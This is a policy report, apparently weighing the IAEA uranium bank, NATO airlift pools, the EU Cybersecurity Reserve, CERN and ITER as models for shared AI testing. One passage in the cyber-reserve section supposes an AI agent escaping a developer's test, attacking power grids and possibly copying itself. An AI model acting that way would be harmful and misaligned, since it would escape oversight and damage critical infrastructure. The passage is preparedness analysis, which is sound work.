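Under normal circumstances, countries buy their uranium on the market or from another government. The IAEA lists five conditions for buying from the reserve:

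- exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply to a nuclear power plant
- the state cannot get the uranium from the market, another state or any other source
- the IAEA's latest safeguards report, on whether nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use, found no diversion of declared material in that state
- the Board is not considering any safeguards problem there
- the state has a comprehensive safeguards agreement that will cover the uranium

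The director general decides whether a request meets these conditions and keeps the Board informed. The Board doesn't have to vote on each request, which should save time and make it harder for a rival to block one. The Board can still affect the outcome by taking up a safeguards problem in the country concerned. NTI adds that the disruption must not have a technical or commercial cause, so a factory breakdown at the supplier or a price dispute would not qualify.

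The recipient pays the full cost of replacing the uranium before the plant prepares the shipment, so donors pay for the stock only once. At the 2010 value of Russia's reserve, a refuelling load of 30 tonnes would cost about $63 million, which a poor country might struggle to raise during an energy crisis. The recipient may use the uranium only in power reactor fuel, and needs the IAEA's permission to enrich it further or resell it.

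The reserve holds uranium hexafluoride, which a factory has to turn into fuel assemblies that fit the buyer's reactor. If the supplier that cut off the uranium also made the assemblies, the buyer would need to find another manufacturer before it could use the IAEA's uranium.

The conditions exclude some of the countries whose nuclear programmes cause the most concern. India voted for the reserve but cannot use it, because it has not placed all its nuclear facilities under safeguards. Iran's disputes with the IAEA would rule it out too. Most states that qualify already cooperate with inspectors, and their enrichment plants would worry their neighbours less.

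### Whether any state has asked

Nobody had requested the uranium since the stock was completed in December 2019, according to an Ulba statement in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, which is dated 21 August without a year. More recent reports support this indirectly, since they put the stock at its full amount. Kazakhstanskaya Pravda reported 60 cylinders and 90 tonnes in January 2026, and Al Bayan (2026), an Emirati newspaper, reported the same tonnage in May.

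It is therefore very likely that no state has drawn on the reserve, since a sale, a rail shipment and the purchase of replacement uranium would have been hard to hide. It is less certain that no state has requested uranium, because a government would send its request to the IAEA, and the operator might never hear of a request that the agency rejected or the government withdrew.

The IAEA and the operator still have to keep the uranium ready to ship. Inspectors tested 24 cylinders with ultrasound in 2023 and the other 36 in 2024, so the plant did not have to empty each one for a pressure test. In September 2025, three IAEA staff and three outside experts reviewed the site's safety. They were satisfied but recommended some improvements, according to Ulba Metallurgical Plant's *Mission complete* (2025).

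In 2026, the reserve drew attention for a different use when negotiators discussed what to do with Iran's highly enriched uranium. RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center Of A Nuclear Deal* reported that Kazakhstan was a possible custodian. But specialists told Al Bayan that the reserve had no legal basis for taking this material, and that Kazakhstan would need a separate agreement, special buildings and new money.

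### Whether an unused reserve has failed

The reserve's supporters never expected it to be used much, and the IAEA described it in 2010 as "designed to be used rarely". But a reserve meant for rare use can still be unnecessary or have rules that are too strict.

The reserve looks affordable purely as insurance. Spreading $150 million over the 17 years from 2019 to 2036 gives about $9 million a year, or less if the IAEA can eventually sell the uranium. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90 per cent of the time produces about 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year. If replacement electricity cost a hypothetical $50 more per megawatt-hour, a year's shutdown would cost almost $400 million. The reserve would therefore pay for itself if it prevented one such shutdown about every 45 years.

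The reserve's main purpose, which this calculation leaves out, is to discourage countries from enriching uranium themselves, and it can do that without selling any. Physics Today's *IAEA launches fuel bank for low enriched uranium* quotes Sam Nunn, NTI's co-chairman, as hoping that the reserve would "encourage countries to avoid going into the fuel-enrichment business". Al Bayan reports that Ernest Moniz, a former American energy secretary, argues that it puts governments planning to enrich in the awkward position of explaining why they would pay for an expensive plant when they could buy from a guaranteed stock.

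The reserve would probably also have gone unused if it had made no difference to countries' decisions about enriching uranium. The United Arab Emirates gave money to the reserve and promised not to enrich uranium, but it made that promise in a 2009 agreement with the United States, ten years before the IAEA had any uranium to sell. Many other countries needed no persuading because they have never wanted to enrich.

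Ukraine's experience gives some support to the sceptics. It stopped buying Russian nuclear fuel after the 2022 invasion, a clear political break with its supplier, but found other suppliers. Gazeta.ru (2026) reports that Britain agreed in 2026 to back a £210 million sale of enriched uranium by the company Urenco to Ukraine's nuclear operator. Ukraine did not need the IAEA's reserve, and could not have used it while Urenco was willing to sell.

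Ukraine had powerful allies, and the reserve is for countries without them. But a country that nobody will supply is also quite likely to be in trouble with the IAEA, which would make it ineligible. The reserve would be most useful to a country in good standing with the IAEA that has few allies and is cut off by its supplier over something other than nuclear policy. There may be few such cases. The reserve holds only enough uranium for one reactor, so the IAEA could not help many countries at once.

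Kazakhstan, which hosts the LEU Bank, is planning a national reserve for its future power stations, with finished fuel assemblies at each one and possibly some low-enriched uranium, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan to create 100-year uranium reserve for future nuclear power plants* (2026). This suggests that a country can still want a national reserve when an international last-resort stock exists. It does not show that the LEU Bank has failed, since Kazakhstan has plenty of uranium and wants to secure a century of supply.

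### Evidence that could settle the question

The best evidence would come from governments that seriously considered enrichment and decided against it. Their feasibility studies, cabinet papers or parliamentary debates might show whether officials counted on the reserve, and whether they would have decided differently without it. Interviews with retired officials could help where the papers are secret. Comparing the number of new enrichment plants before and after 2019 would provide weak evidence, because few countries build them and cost, alliances and military aims also affect the decision.

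Researchers could also study power companies, since a company that trusted the reserve might keep less spare fuel or accept a contract with a single supplier. If companies in eligible countries hold as much spare fuel as those in ineligible ones, the reserve has probably not reassured them much. The IAEA could also publish the number of enquiries it has received, without naming the countries.

The founders of an AI reserve, such as computing time set aside for emergency tests, could collect this evidence from the start by asking each member what it would buy for itself if the reserve did not exist. Five years later, they could check whether the member had bought it anyway.

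A drill would test whether the reserve works. A volunteer country could submit a mock request, and the IAEA could time each step until a loaded train leaves Ulba. The drill should include the fuel factory and the railways in Russia or China, because the IAEA controls neither.

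## Military airlift bought by the flight hour

Shared transport aircraft get far more use than the uranium reserve in Kazakhstan. Many European armed forces need to move helicopters or armoured vehicles thousands of kilometres, but too rarely to justify buying their own heavy aircraft. Twelve countries therefore share three Boeing C-17s under the Strategic Airlift Capability (SAC). Nine countries charter larger Antonov An-124s under the Strategic Airlift International Solution (SALIS). Hungary, Norway, Poland and Slovenia belong to both.

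| | SAC | SALIS |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Three C-17s, up to 77 tonnes each | Up to five An-124s, up to 120 tonnes each |
| Operator | Military crews from the member states | Antonov, a Ukrainian company |
| Hours bought per year | 3,165, plus 335 for contingencies | At least 1,500 |
| Hours flown | About 2,800 in 2010 | 2,103 in 2022 |
| Length of commitment | 30 years, to 2038 | Five years |

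### Shares in three aircraft

The C-17 project grew out of Sweden's plan to buy its own aircraft, which proved too expensive. Other countries had the same problem, and the group had to decide quickly because Boeing was threatening to close the production line. They declared their interest in 2006, their memorandum of understanding took effect on 23 September 2008, and the first aircraft arrived in July 2009.

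Under the memorandum, each state declares how many flight hours it wants per year and pays in proportion. The memorandum's first amendment lists the shares and the planned costs in 2007 dollars. The table shows the result of applying the shares to those costs for four of the twelve members.

| Member | Hours a year | Share of purchase cost | Running costs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 45 | $15 million | $1.9 million |
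| Norway | 400 | $134 million | $16.8 million |
| Sweden | 550 | $184 million | $23.1 million |
| United States | 1,000 | $361 million | $42.1 million |

The United States covered most of its share of the purchase by supplying one of the three aircraft. Members also send staff in proportion to their flight hours, according to Defence and Security, a trade magazine.

NATO holds legal title to the aircraft, but each country decides how to use its own hours. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Team Airlift* (2009) reports that the wing's commander only has to judge whether a mission is safe for the crew and aircraft. Other members can keep their own people off a flight they object to but can't veto it. Brigadier General Richard Johnston, who chaired the steering board, said the programme would fail if every mission needed unanimous agreement.

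The charter of the NATO body that first owned the aircraft gives each member one vote and requires the board to agree unanimously on budgets and contracts (Vlada Republike Slovenije, *Uredba o ratifikaciji Ustanovne listine Organizacije zveze Nato za upravljanje zračnega prevoza*, 2008). This protects small members from unexpected bills without letting them block another member's flights.

The host-state terms were also easier than those for the Moscow warning centre. Hungary offered the base at Pápa and registered the aircraft as its own. The charter could rely on existing visiting-forces agreements to cover the owning body's military staff, so the members did not have to create new legal protections.

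### What an hour costs

Planned running costs were $133 million a year, or about $42,000 for each of the 3,165 declared hours. Spreading the purchase cost over the 26 budgeted years of operation adds another $13,000 an hour. These figures come from a plan made before the first flight, so actual spending may have been quite different.

Only about $25 million of the yearly running costs, or $7,800 per flight hour, depends on how much the aircraft fly. This covers things such as fuel, airport services and refuelling in the air. Most of the rest pays for maintenance support, staff and administration, which the members owe even if the aircraft stay on the ground. At the 2,800 hours flown in 2010, the total running cost would have been about $46,500 per flight hour.

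Use of the aircraft took time to build up. They flew about 1,500 hours in their first year, when every mission still needed an American pilot, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Multinational C-17 Finds Full Capability Slow Going*. Tuokko (2013) reports in *Heavy Airlift Wing C-17s reach 12,000 flight hours* that by mid-November 2013 they had flown more than 2,800 hours that year and were expected to reach the full 3,165. A new AI laboratory could likewise need several years to reach its planned number of tests, even if its members want to use it.

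Hours flown are imperfect evidence of need, because members have already paid most of the cost. A defence ministry with 40 hours left in December may send cargo by air that could have gone by ship. The wing's first commander expected members to press one another to avoid unproductive flights.

Before Sweden joined, its Green Party made a related objection in a paper published by the Swedish parliament (Sveriges riksdag), complaining that the government was committing money for 25 years without explaining why it needed 550 hours a year. By 2016 Sweden no longer needed heavy transport to Afghanistan and was using the C-17s to supply its troops in Mali, according to the Swedish Armed Forces' *Grey Giants* (2016). It shared a flight every third week with Finland, Norway and the Netherlands. The government could not have predicted the Mali flights in 2008, but it could use its hours there because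 they were not tied to any particular operation.

### Spare hours, trades and departures

The amendment sets aside 335 hours a year for contingencies. Each member is entitled to a part of them in proportion to its share of the running costs, so Sweden gets about 58 and no country can claim the whole reserve. Members pay only the variable costs, such as fuel, for these hours. At the planned rates, Sweden's 58 hours would cost about $460,000, compared with $2.4 million for the same number of ordinary hours.

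Members can also trade hours, according to the U.S. Air Force's *NATO forces a step closer to obtaining C-17s*. Suppose Norway has 20 hours to spare and Poland is short of 20. Norway has already committed about $34,000 per hour to fixed costs, so it gains from any price above zero, provided that Poland pays for the fuel. Instead of paying Norway for the hours, Poland could give back 20 hours the following year.

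The aircraft are harder to share when some are out of service. *C-17s in Hungary* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2011) reports that a departing commander left his successor two broken aircraft and six priority missions due by Tuesday. He said this was abnormal, but the fleet has only three aircraft, so two breakdowns remove most of its capacity. If members cannot settle a scheduling conflict, the commander decides, though as of 2011 he had not had to.

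Denmark, Italy, Latvia, Slovakia and the Czech Republic left the project before it began flying. In response, the remaining members adopted an amendment that lowered the ceiling on total spending from $5.9 billion to $5.3 billion, and they postponed a hangar and a headquarters building. Without the hangar, mechanics had to work on the aircraft outdoors through the Hungarian winter. According to NATO's *Strategic airlift*, the programme moved to new facilities, including a large hangar, in 2016.

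A departure now would be more expensive because the members have fixed costs to cover. If Sweden left and nobody took over its hours, the fixed cost of each remaining hour would rise by 21 per cent, to about $41,400. The Dutch, with 500 hours, would owe $3.6 million more a year. The charter sets no standard price for leaving, so a departing state has to agree terms with the remaining members, who can demand compensation. If the members sell jointly financed assets, they divide the proceeds according to what each has paid, unless the board decides otherwise. All twelve founding countries still belong to the programme, so the rule on leaving has not yet been applied to a founder.

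Declared hours also help the owners decide when to expand. Johnston said in 2009 that they would need to consider a fourth C-17 once demand passed 3,500 hours a year. They still have three. A similar group that shares Airbus tankers has grown faster. The group ordered a tenth aircraft after Belgium added 1,000 flight hours in 2023, and two more after Denmark and Sweden joined in 2025. A request for hours is more convincing than a general statement of interest because the country has to pay for the hours it requests.

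### Antonovs on call

SALIS members own no aircraft. Under a contract signed in October 2021, Antonov's Leipzig company must provide one An-124 within 72 hours, a second within six days, a third within nine days, and two more if available. In return, the members together commit to using at least 1,500 flight hours a year.

NATO publishes these terms but gives no hourly price and mentions no separate retainer. A minimum purchase can serve much the same purpose as a retainer. Suppose an hour costs a hypothetical $40,000 and the members must pay for 1,500 hours a year even if they fly fewer. Antonov can then count on $60 million a year to keep crews and aircraft available. If the members fly only 1,000 hours, each hour effectively costs them $60,000. The minimum also gives them a reason to use the aircraft for routine deliveries, which a pure standby fee of the same amount would not.

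NATO reports that the members used 2,103 hours in 2022, 40 per cent more than the minimum. The 603 extra hours are better evidence of demand than a full timetable at Pápa, because the members could have saved the whole price of each extra hour by not flying it.

The members used those hours in the year Russia invaded Ukraine. SALIS had started in 2006 with a Russian-Ukrainian joint venture, but Antonov had been the only contractor since January 2019. The members therefore no longer relied on a Russian company when the war began, but their only supplier was Ukrainian. Fighting near Kyiv soon destroyed Antonov's An-225, the world's largest aircraft, which had also flown for SALIS.

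NATO's procurement agency amended the contract in May 2022 because the war had affected Antonov's fleet and maintenance. The guarantee seems to have weakened. European Security & Defence (2021) reported in November 2021 that the company would keep two An-124s permanently available at Leipzig, but NATO now lists a second aircraft only at six days' notice. The contract remained in force, however, and the members received more than their minimum hours in the first year of the war.

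Short contracts have also made SALIS easier to leave, and its membership has fallen from 16 at the start to nine today. It was meant to last only until members found a long-term solution, but it continued, and the word "Interim" in its name became "International". Czechia and Slovakia, which dropped out of the C-17 purchase, are among the current members. They get access to heavy aircraft without a commitment to 2038, but they have to negotiate again when the contract ends, and the supplier may then ask for a higher price.

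Without Antonov's prices, the break-even formula cannot show whether owning or hiring is cheaper. The four countries that pay for both presumably do so because the An-124 carries heavier loads, while the C-17 can land on rough airstrips in dangerous areas with a military crew.

### Selling AI tests by the hour

States could divide an AI evaluation facility into hours in much the same way. Suppose it employs 20 evaluators who each spend 1,500 hours a year on tests, for a total of 30,000 hours. A member with a 2 per cent share could use 600 of those hours as it liked. Kenya, for example, could rerun the fraud tests in Kiswahili each time a developer updated a model. It has no documented right to do this in the network of AI institutes.

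A right to a fixed amount of use would also help ministries defend the expense at home. Estonia's defence minister can say what the country gets for its $1.9 million a year, and parliament can check whether the armed forces used all 45 flight hours. An AI minister who had paid for international cooperation in general would find it much harder to say what the country got for its money.

Between emergencies, the evaluators could retest updated models, check safeguards in more languages, or examine a system that a ministry wants to buy. A team that does this routine work every week will be better prepared for an urgent case than one that has only run drills. The facility could reserve a tenth of its hours for incidents and charge members only for the extra computing, as SAC does with its contingency flights. Members could trade other spare hours or use them for training, much as users of the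 EU's cyber reserve can convert unused services.

Governments that don't want their own laboratory could copy SALIS by guaranteeing a private evaluator a minimum number of tests. An evaluator with a five-year order could afford to hire specialists before the next dangerous model appears. The contract should also set response times, since the evaluator may also serve other governments.

Hours of AI testing vary more than hours of C-17 flight, however. A biologist who writes tests about pathogens cannot take over from a specialist in cyber attacks, so a member with 600 spare hours might still find that the specialists it needs are fully booked. Computing also costs far more for some tests than for others. A facility could sell separate shares for each field and bill members for computing at cost, but members would then find it harder to trade hours with each other.

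Members might also buy too few hours because they can benefit from one another's tests. A flight that carries Norwegian trucks to Mali doesn't help Romania, but Romania can read a Norwegian test report as easily as Norway can, so each government has a reason to reduce its share and wait for others to publish. The facility could use a common budget to pay for tests that every member wants, and sell hours only for national requests, such as tests in a particular language.

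The developer's permission is the hardest limit to get around. Military flights need permission too, and Swedish planners have to give accurate details of each load to get the right diplomatic permits for the route. But crews can often fly around a country that closes its airspace, whereas evaluators have no other way to access an unreleased model if its developer refuses, however many hours their governments have bought. The facility could credit the member with the lost hours, but it would still have to pay the evaluators who had been waiting to start.

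## The European Union's reserve of cyber-incident responders

The European Union hires private security companies in advance to help during large cyber incidents, much as the SALIS countries keep Antonov's aircraft on call. The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Solidarity Act* (2025) created this EU Cybersecurity Reserve, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs it. The reserve relies on company staff, whereas states lend their own teams after a nuclear accident.

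### From a request to a response

In a member state, only the national cyber crisis authority or the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) can request help from the reserve, so a hospital under attack cannot do so itself. The request goes to ENISA through the country's single contact point. CERT-EU, the response team for the EU's own institutions, makes requests on their behalf.

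The incident must be at least "significant", a term the Act borrows from NIS2, an earlier directive on network security. An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to other people. The victim must also belong to a critical sector, such as energy or health, or be an EU body.

The authority has to take all appropriate measures of its own first. Its request then describes:

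- the organisation affected and the possible impact, including on other member states
- the service it wants and how it plans to use it
- what it has already done to limit the damage
- any other help available to the victim

ENISA must answer a request within 48 hours, so an authority that applies on Friday evening should have a decision by Sunday evening. The Act sets no deadline for the responders' arrival. It requires only that firms be able to provide the service "within a short timeframe".

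If several requests arrive together, ENISA and the European Commission rank them by the incident's severity, the type of victim, the likely impact, the risk of spread across borders, and the efforts the user has already made. Organisations that NIS2 classes as essential, which include many large energy companies and hospitals, get higher priority. If two requests still rank equally, a member state goes ahead of an EU institution or an outside country.

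ENISA pays the firms from the Digital Europe Programme, which also paid for the pilot AI laboratory for market inspectors. The Act sets no fee for member states. It allows ENISA to resell or donate services to EU institutions and associated countries, so ENISA could in principle charge those users.

The firm and the user sign an agreement that covers liability, using a template from ENISA, and the victim may sign too. The Commission, ENISA and the user have no contractual liability for damage the services cause to third parties. If a responder shut down a hospital's server and a neighbouring clinic lost patient records stored on it, the clinic would probably have to claim against the firm or the hospital. These terms are less generous to the helper than the nuclear assistance convention, under which the country that asked for help normally takes over such claims, but a commercial firm can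 insure itself and include the premium in its price.

### Terms for countries outside the EU

A country outside the EU can use the reserve only if it has joined the Digital Europe Programme under an agreement that covers the reserve. It must give the Commission details of its response teams and its preparations for large incidents, and update this information every year. The Commission then checks that the country has kept to its agreement and prepared adequately, and that supporting it would fit EU foreign and security policy. If so, the Commission asks the Council, which represents the member states, to authorise support.

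An authorisation lasts at most a year, though the Council can renew it. The Council normally takes up to eight weeks to decide, so a country would struggle to join in the middle of an attack. Once it has joined, it can ask for help with a significant incident, as member states can. The Commission decides on each request and must reply "without undue delay", but no 48-hour limit applies.

Moldova went through these steps fairly quickly. It amended its programme agreement on 20 May 2025 (EU Neighbours East, *Moldova moves closer to joining EU Cybersecurity Reserve*), and the Council had agreed to its inclusion by 14 July (Agence Europe, *EU includes Moldova in its cybersecurity reserve to deepen digital cooperation*, 2025). That authorisation would have lapsed in about July 2026 unless renewed. Ukraine gained access in June 2026 (Poireault, *EU Security Experts to Support Ukrainian Orgs in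 Case of Cyber-Attacks*, 2026).

### Thirty-six million euros and a ranking of firms

ENISA's *How will the EU Cybersecurity Reserve be funded?* reports that the Commission gave the agency €36 million over three years under an agreement signed in August 2025. This is in addition to ENISA's ordinary budget, which was €26.9 million in 2025, according to GIT Sicherheit (2025). The European Parliament's *Cyber Solidarity Act* (2025), adopted in April 2024, had estimated the reserve's cost at about €44.5 million, so ENISA received roughly a fifth less than estimated.

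Split evenly, €36 million gives each of the 27 member states about €444,000 a year, before any share for EU institutions or associated countries. At a hypothetical €1,500 per expert per day, this would pay for ten responders for about a month. If only a few states need help in any year, each can receive much more than an even share, which is the main financial argument for pooling the money.

ENISA mostly buys the services through framework contracts, which fix the terms and a maximum value in advance so that it can place orders quickly. It ranks the winning firms. Under such "cascade" contracts, the buyer usually offers each job to the top-ranked firm first and moves down the list if that firm cannot take it.

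| Users | Maximum or estimated value | Firms, in order of rank | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU institutions and bodies | €1.2 million over three years | Span (Croatia), certSIGN (Romania), NVISO (Belgium) | Signed 16 April 2026 |
| Poland | €900,000 over three years | Efigo and DC9 (Poland), Uni Systems (Luxembourg) | Signed 31 March 2026 |
| Nine member states | €18 million over four years | Three firms to be chosen | Open to bids in June 2026 |
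| Moldova, urgent contract | About €250,000 | GMV (Spain) | Awarded in 2025 |
| Ukraine, urgent contract | €250,000 | None | Closed without a winner, June 2026 |

Competition for the contracts varied. ENISA (2026) received 14 bids for the contract covering EU institutions but only three for Poland. A high-ranking firm may also pass much of the work to others. certSIGN, the second firm on the list for EU institutions, declared that it would subcontract 80 per cent of its contract's value, so an institution that calls it may well be helped by another company's staff.

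Patterno's *IT Cybersecurity Services for the EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2026) lists nine states in the newest tender, with up to €2 million for each: Austria, Belgium, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Luxembourg, Slovakia and Sweden. If all 27 member states had contracts of this size and used them fully, the cost would be €13.5 million a year, compared with present funding that averages €12 million. Buyers usually expect to spend well below a framework contract's maximum, but a year with several large attacks could exhaust the budget.

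ENISA expected the reserve to be fully operational by the end of 2025, according to ComplexDiscovery. ENISA signed the contracts for EU institutions and Poland in spring 2026 and was still seeking bids for the nine states that summer, though older contracts may have covered some of them in the meantime. Contracting firms in advance avoids having to hire them during an attack, but ENISA says a normal procurement takes about eight months.

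### Days that nobody uses

The Act allows ENISA to reserve a firm's services in advance, as with a retainer. If no incident uses up these "pre-committed" services, they convert into preparedness work such as training or exercises. ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025) counts them in "expert days". Each firm has to state its conversion terms in its bid, while competition for the contract gives it a reason to offer good ones.

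If ENISA reserves 300 expert days for a country and incidents take up 60 of them, the firm could spend the other 240 testing hospital networks and rehearsing an attack with hospital staff. The country would then benefit from the money even in a year with few incidents, and the responders would get to know systems they may later have to restore.

Deciding when to convert is difficult. If the country uses all 240 days in October, it has none left for an attack in December, but if it waits until late December, the firm cannot do 240 days' work before the year ends. Converting the days in stages and holding back a minimum until the end of the year would help. The European Parliament and Council also let unused money for the reserve carry over automatically into the following year, which reduces the pressure to spend it on whatever training is available.

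Conversion makes total use a poor measure of demand, because every contract could be fully used by the end of the year without a single incident. The Commission's first evaluation of the Act, due by 5 February 2027, must report the percentage of services converted and the average time to deploy. These figures would be a far better measure of how much of the reserve works as an emergency service.

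### One known deployment

The only publicly known deployment up to December 2026 was in Moldova, for the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025. ENISA skipped the normal procurement procedure because there was not enough time to complete it. ENISA's *Annual List of Contractors 2025* (2026) lists GMV's contract as worth between €15,000 and €143,000, well below the estimate of about €250,000. It is unclear how many people GMV sent, or how much of their work was responding to an attack rather than preparing for one.

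Four firms bid for the urgent contract to support Ukraine, but ENISA closed the competition without choosing one and gave the reason only as "other". ENISA (2026) had justified the contract by the "sudden and immediate withdrawal of existing support to Ukraine", without naming the donor. The notice appeared on 19 June 2026, the same week that Ukraine gained the right to request help from the reserve. According to ENISA's *Public Procurement*, a separate tender for associated countries was still in progress at about that time. It may have filled the gap since.

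No activation of the reserve by a member state or an EU institution appears to be public, and neither does any report on its use. The reserve may still have been used. A user must send the Commission a summary within two months of receiving help, and ENISA must report to a group of member-state officials at least twice a year, but the Act does not require anyone to publish these reports.

### Overlap, secrecy and dependence on private firms

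In 2023, the European Court of Auditors warned that the proposed law could make the EU's cybersecurity arrangements more complex. The proposal partly overlapped with ENISA's Support Action, which bought preparedness and response services for member states, and with the joint Cyber Rapid Response Teams that several states ran. The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence reports that experts from eight countries went to Moldova for its presidential election and referendum in 2024. Within a year, the EU had hired GMV to support Moldova through another election.

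Supporters can answer that the two kinds of help complement each other, as the Act requires. During a wide attack, governments may want to keep their own experts at home, while hired firms could still send people. The overlap with the Support Action should be temporary, since that programme ends in 2026 and the Polish contract already serves both. However, the Act also funds member states that send technical help to one another, which adds another route. An official in the middle of an attack may have to choose among three or four offers with different forms and conditions, so it would help if ENISA could direct callers to the right one.

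Secrecy is harder to resolve. During the negotiations, national governments wanted to keep control of information about attacks on their own networks and pressed for participation to stay voluntary. Under the final text, ENISA can review a major incident only if the states concerned approve, and they can ask it to anonymise the report. Publishing a version of the report is optional. The argument for these limits is that victims who expect embarrassment may not ask for help. But ENISA could publish the number of requests, refusals and expert days each year without identifying any victim, which would give taxpayers and other governments some basis for judging whether the reserve is worth copying.

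Relying on private firms carries risks, since a responder sees a victim's weaknesses and may later sell it security products. The Act tries to limit these risks by requiring proof of impartiality, protection of confidential information and, where a member state demands them, security clearances. Once a European certification scheme takes effect, firms will have two years to obtain a certificate. ENISA was still consulting on that scheme in summer 2026, according to MLex's *Consultation open on EU cybersecurity certification scheme for managed services* (2026).

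ENISA also checks who ultimately owns each firm, because a foreign owner might put pressure on it. This protects sensitive information but shrinks the supply of responders. Some of the best-known incident-response companies, such as CrowdStrike and Google's Mandiant, are American. The Act permits exceptions for foreign-controlled firms based in the EU if there is a real risk that European-controlled firms cannot supply what the reserve needs. Hiring only public employees would avoid most of these problems, but the EU would have to pay a large standing team even in years with few incidents and compete with the same companies for staff.

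### An attack by an AI agent

If an AI agent escaped from a test on a developer's servers and broke into power companies in Finland and Estonia, the reserve could help with much of the response. Eligibility depends on the damage and the victim, so neither country would have to prove that an AI system was responsible before asking for help. The responders could isolate infected machines, change stolen passwords and restore the control systems from backups, as they would after an attack by people.

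The responders would have much more trouble stopping the agent at its source. Traces in the power companies' networks may show which commands the agent ran, but probably not what instructions it was following, which other targets it had chosen or whether it had copied itself. The developer's logs are more likely to contain that information. No article of the Act entitles ENISA, a user or a hired firm to see the logs, examine the model or make the developer shut the agent down. The Commission can demand information from developers under the AI Act, but the reserve's procedure includes no step for using that power, and a formal demand may take longer than the attack.

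If an agent were built on an open-weight model, the responders could download and study the model, but the developer would have no logs if the agent ran on somebody else's computers. The responders would need the hosting company's cooperation instead, and the Act gives them no right to that either.

The 48-hour limit is also long when the attacker is an AI agent that works without rest and can attack many organisations at once. A faster answer would not be enough if twenty countries asked for help on the same day, because several of them might have contracts with the same firms. ENISA would need to know how many people each firm could send at once across all its contracts, including commercial ones.

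Some AI incidents might not qualify. AI development is not itself a critical sector under NIS2, so a European developer whose model weights had been stolen might be ineligible unless it also counted as, for example, a cloud provider. The theft could be far more dangerous than a disruption at a single hospital, which would qualify.

The Commission can correct part of this without a new law, since the Act lets it specify which types of response service the reserve must contain. It could add specialists who know how to investigate AI agents. ENISA could also seek voluntary agreements with the main developers. Each agreement would name a contact available at night, set a time limit for suspending a suspicious agent and require the developer to preserve the agent's logs. The Paris Declaration's signatories want to build on existing cybersecurity arrangements, and these agreements would be a cheap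 way to do so. They would still depend on developers being willing to sign, and Declaration signatories outside the Digital Europe Programme could not call on the reserve's responders.

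## CERN, ITER and proposals for a joint AI laboratory

The EU's cyber reserve hires companies that already have staff and equipment, but states that want a large scientific machine usually have to build it themselves. CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, collects cash from its members and buys most of what it needs. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, receives most of its members' contributions as finished components.

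People who want a joint AI laboratory usually cite CERN. In February 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promised to replicate CERN's success with "AI gigafactories", huge computing centres for training models (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). She was thinking of shared machines and talented researchers, not of how CERN's members pay. But the form of payment affects who can change a design and who pays for mistakes.

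### Cash in proportion to income

Twelve countries signed CERN's convention in 1953. It requires each member to pay a share of the budget based on its average national income over three years. Members now pay more than a billion Swiss francs a year in total, about a fifth of which comes from Germany. Each member has one vote on the council, which can cap a country's share or reduce it in special circumstances.

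A country that joins later also makes a special payment towards what earlier members have already built. An AI laboratory could copy this rule to discourage countries from waiting for others to pay for construction.

Cash contributions let CERN's managers choose a supplier, change a specification and pay for the change from one budget, but they do not prevent overruns. In 2001 the managers told members that the Large Hadron Collider, the laboratory's main machine, and related work would cost about 850 million Swiss francs more than planned. CERN covered this mostly by cutting other research, spreading payments over more years and borrowing €300 million from the European Investment Bank. The collider started in 2008, three years later than planned in 2001.

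CERN also accepts some contributions in kind. Universities and national laboratories built much of the LHC's detectors, and the United States supplied some of its magnets. In March 2007 the supports inside one magnet built by Fermilab, an American laboratory, broke during a pressure test in the tunnel. Engineers from CERN and Fermilab designed a reinforcement and installed it within months without moving the magnets. CERN was in charge of the whole machine and had its own engineers and money to put into the repair, even though a partner had supplied the faulty part.

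### Paying in parts

ITER's members are China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. They signed the ITER agreement in November 2006. The EU, as host, contributes the largest share of construction, and the other six contribute smaller, equal shares. About nine-tenths of the contributions are in kind.

The central ITER Organization designs the reactor and specifies each component. It then signs an arrangement with a member country's agency, which hires and pays manufacturers. When the work meets the agreed milestones, the member receives a credit towards its share. The partners fixed the value of these credits in advance, so they do not depend on a component's actual cost. If a member receives a credit of €100 million for a component that costs €150 million, it pays the extra €50 million.

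Contributing to ITER in kind appeals to governments because most of their money goes to their own industry, which learns to make difficult parts, and they don't pay for another member's overrun. But it means nobody knows exactly what ITER costs, because members don't have to report what they spend.

Design changes are the weak point. For example, if ITER's engineers find that a cooling pipe has to move ten centimetres, the change may raise costs for an agency that gets no extra credit for it, and may affect a neighbouring part that a factory in another country has already started. The agency then has a good reason to object, and for years the central organisation had little money of its own to settle the matter. A critical management review in 2013 called for stronger central leadership. Bernard Bigot, who became director general in 2015, when the agreement was more than eight years old,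 obtained more authority over the national agencies and a reserve fund to pay for design changes.

Mismatched parts complicated the assembly of the reactor's vacuum vessel. Workers have to weld together nine steel sectors, four from South Korea and five from Europe, with very little tolerance. The edges of the first Korean sectors deviated from the specified dimensions, so the automatic welding tools could not join them as planned. Contractors had to add metal to some surfaces and machine others. Inspectors also found cracks in the cooling pipes of the Korean-supplied thermal shields. In July 2023 workers removed a section of the reactor for repair, 14 months after installing it.

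If the project had been funded in cash, one team would have chosen the factory, inspected its work and decided whether to pay, whereas ITER divided these jobs between the central organisation and a national agency. That team could still have bought a badly finished sector, and in-kind supply has worked for some very demanding parts. Europe and Japan made the 19 largest upright magnets, including a spare, from superconductor produced in six of the seven members. The partners had agreed on common specifications and tests for the superconductor before production started.

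### What the 2024 schedule changed

| Plan | Start of operation | Start with full fusion fuel | Estimated construction cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 agreement | 2016 | – | About €5 billion |
| 2016 schedule | 2025 | 2035 | Roughly €20 billion |
| 2024 schedule | 2034 | 2039 | About €5 billion more |

The costs in the table are approximate and do not all use the same year's prices. In 2018, the US Department of Energy estimated ITER's total cost at $65 billion, a figure that the ITER Organization disputed.

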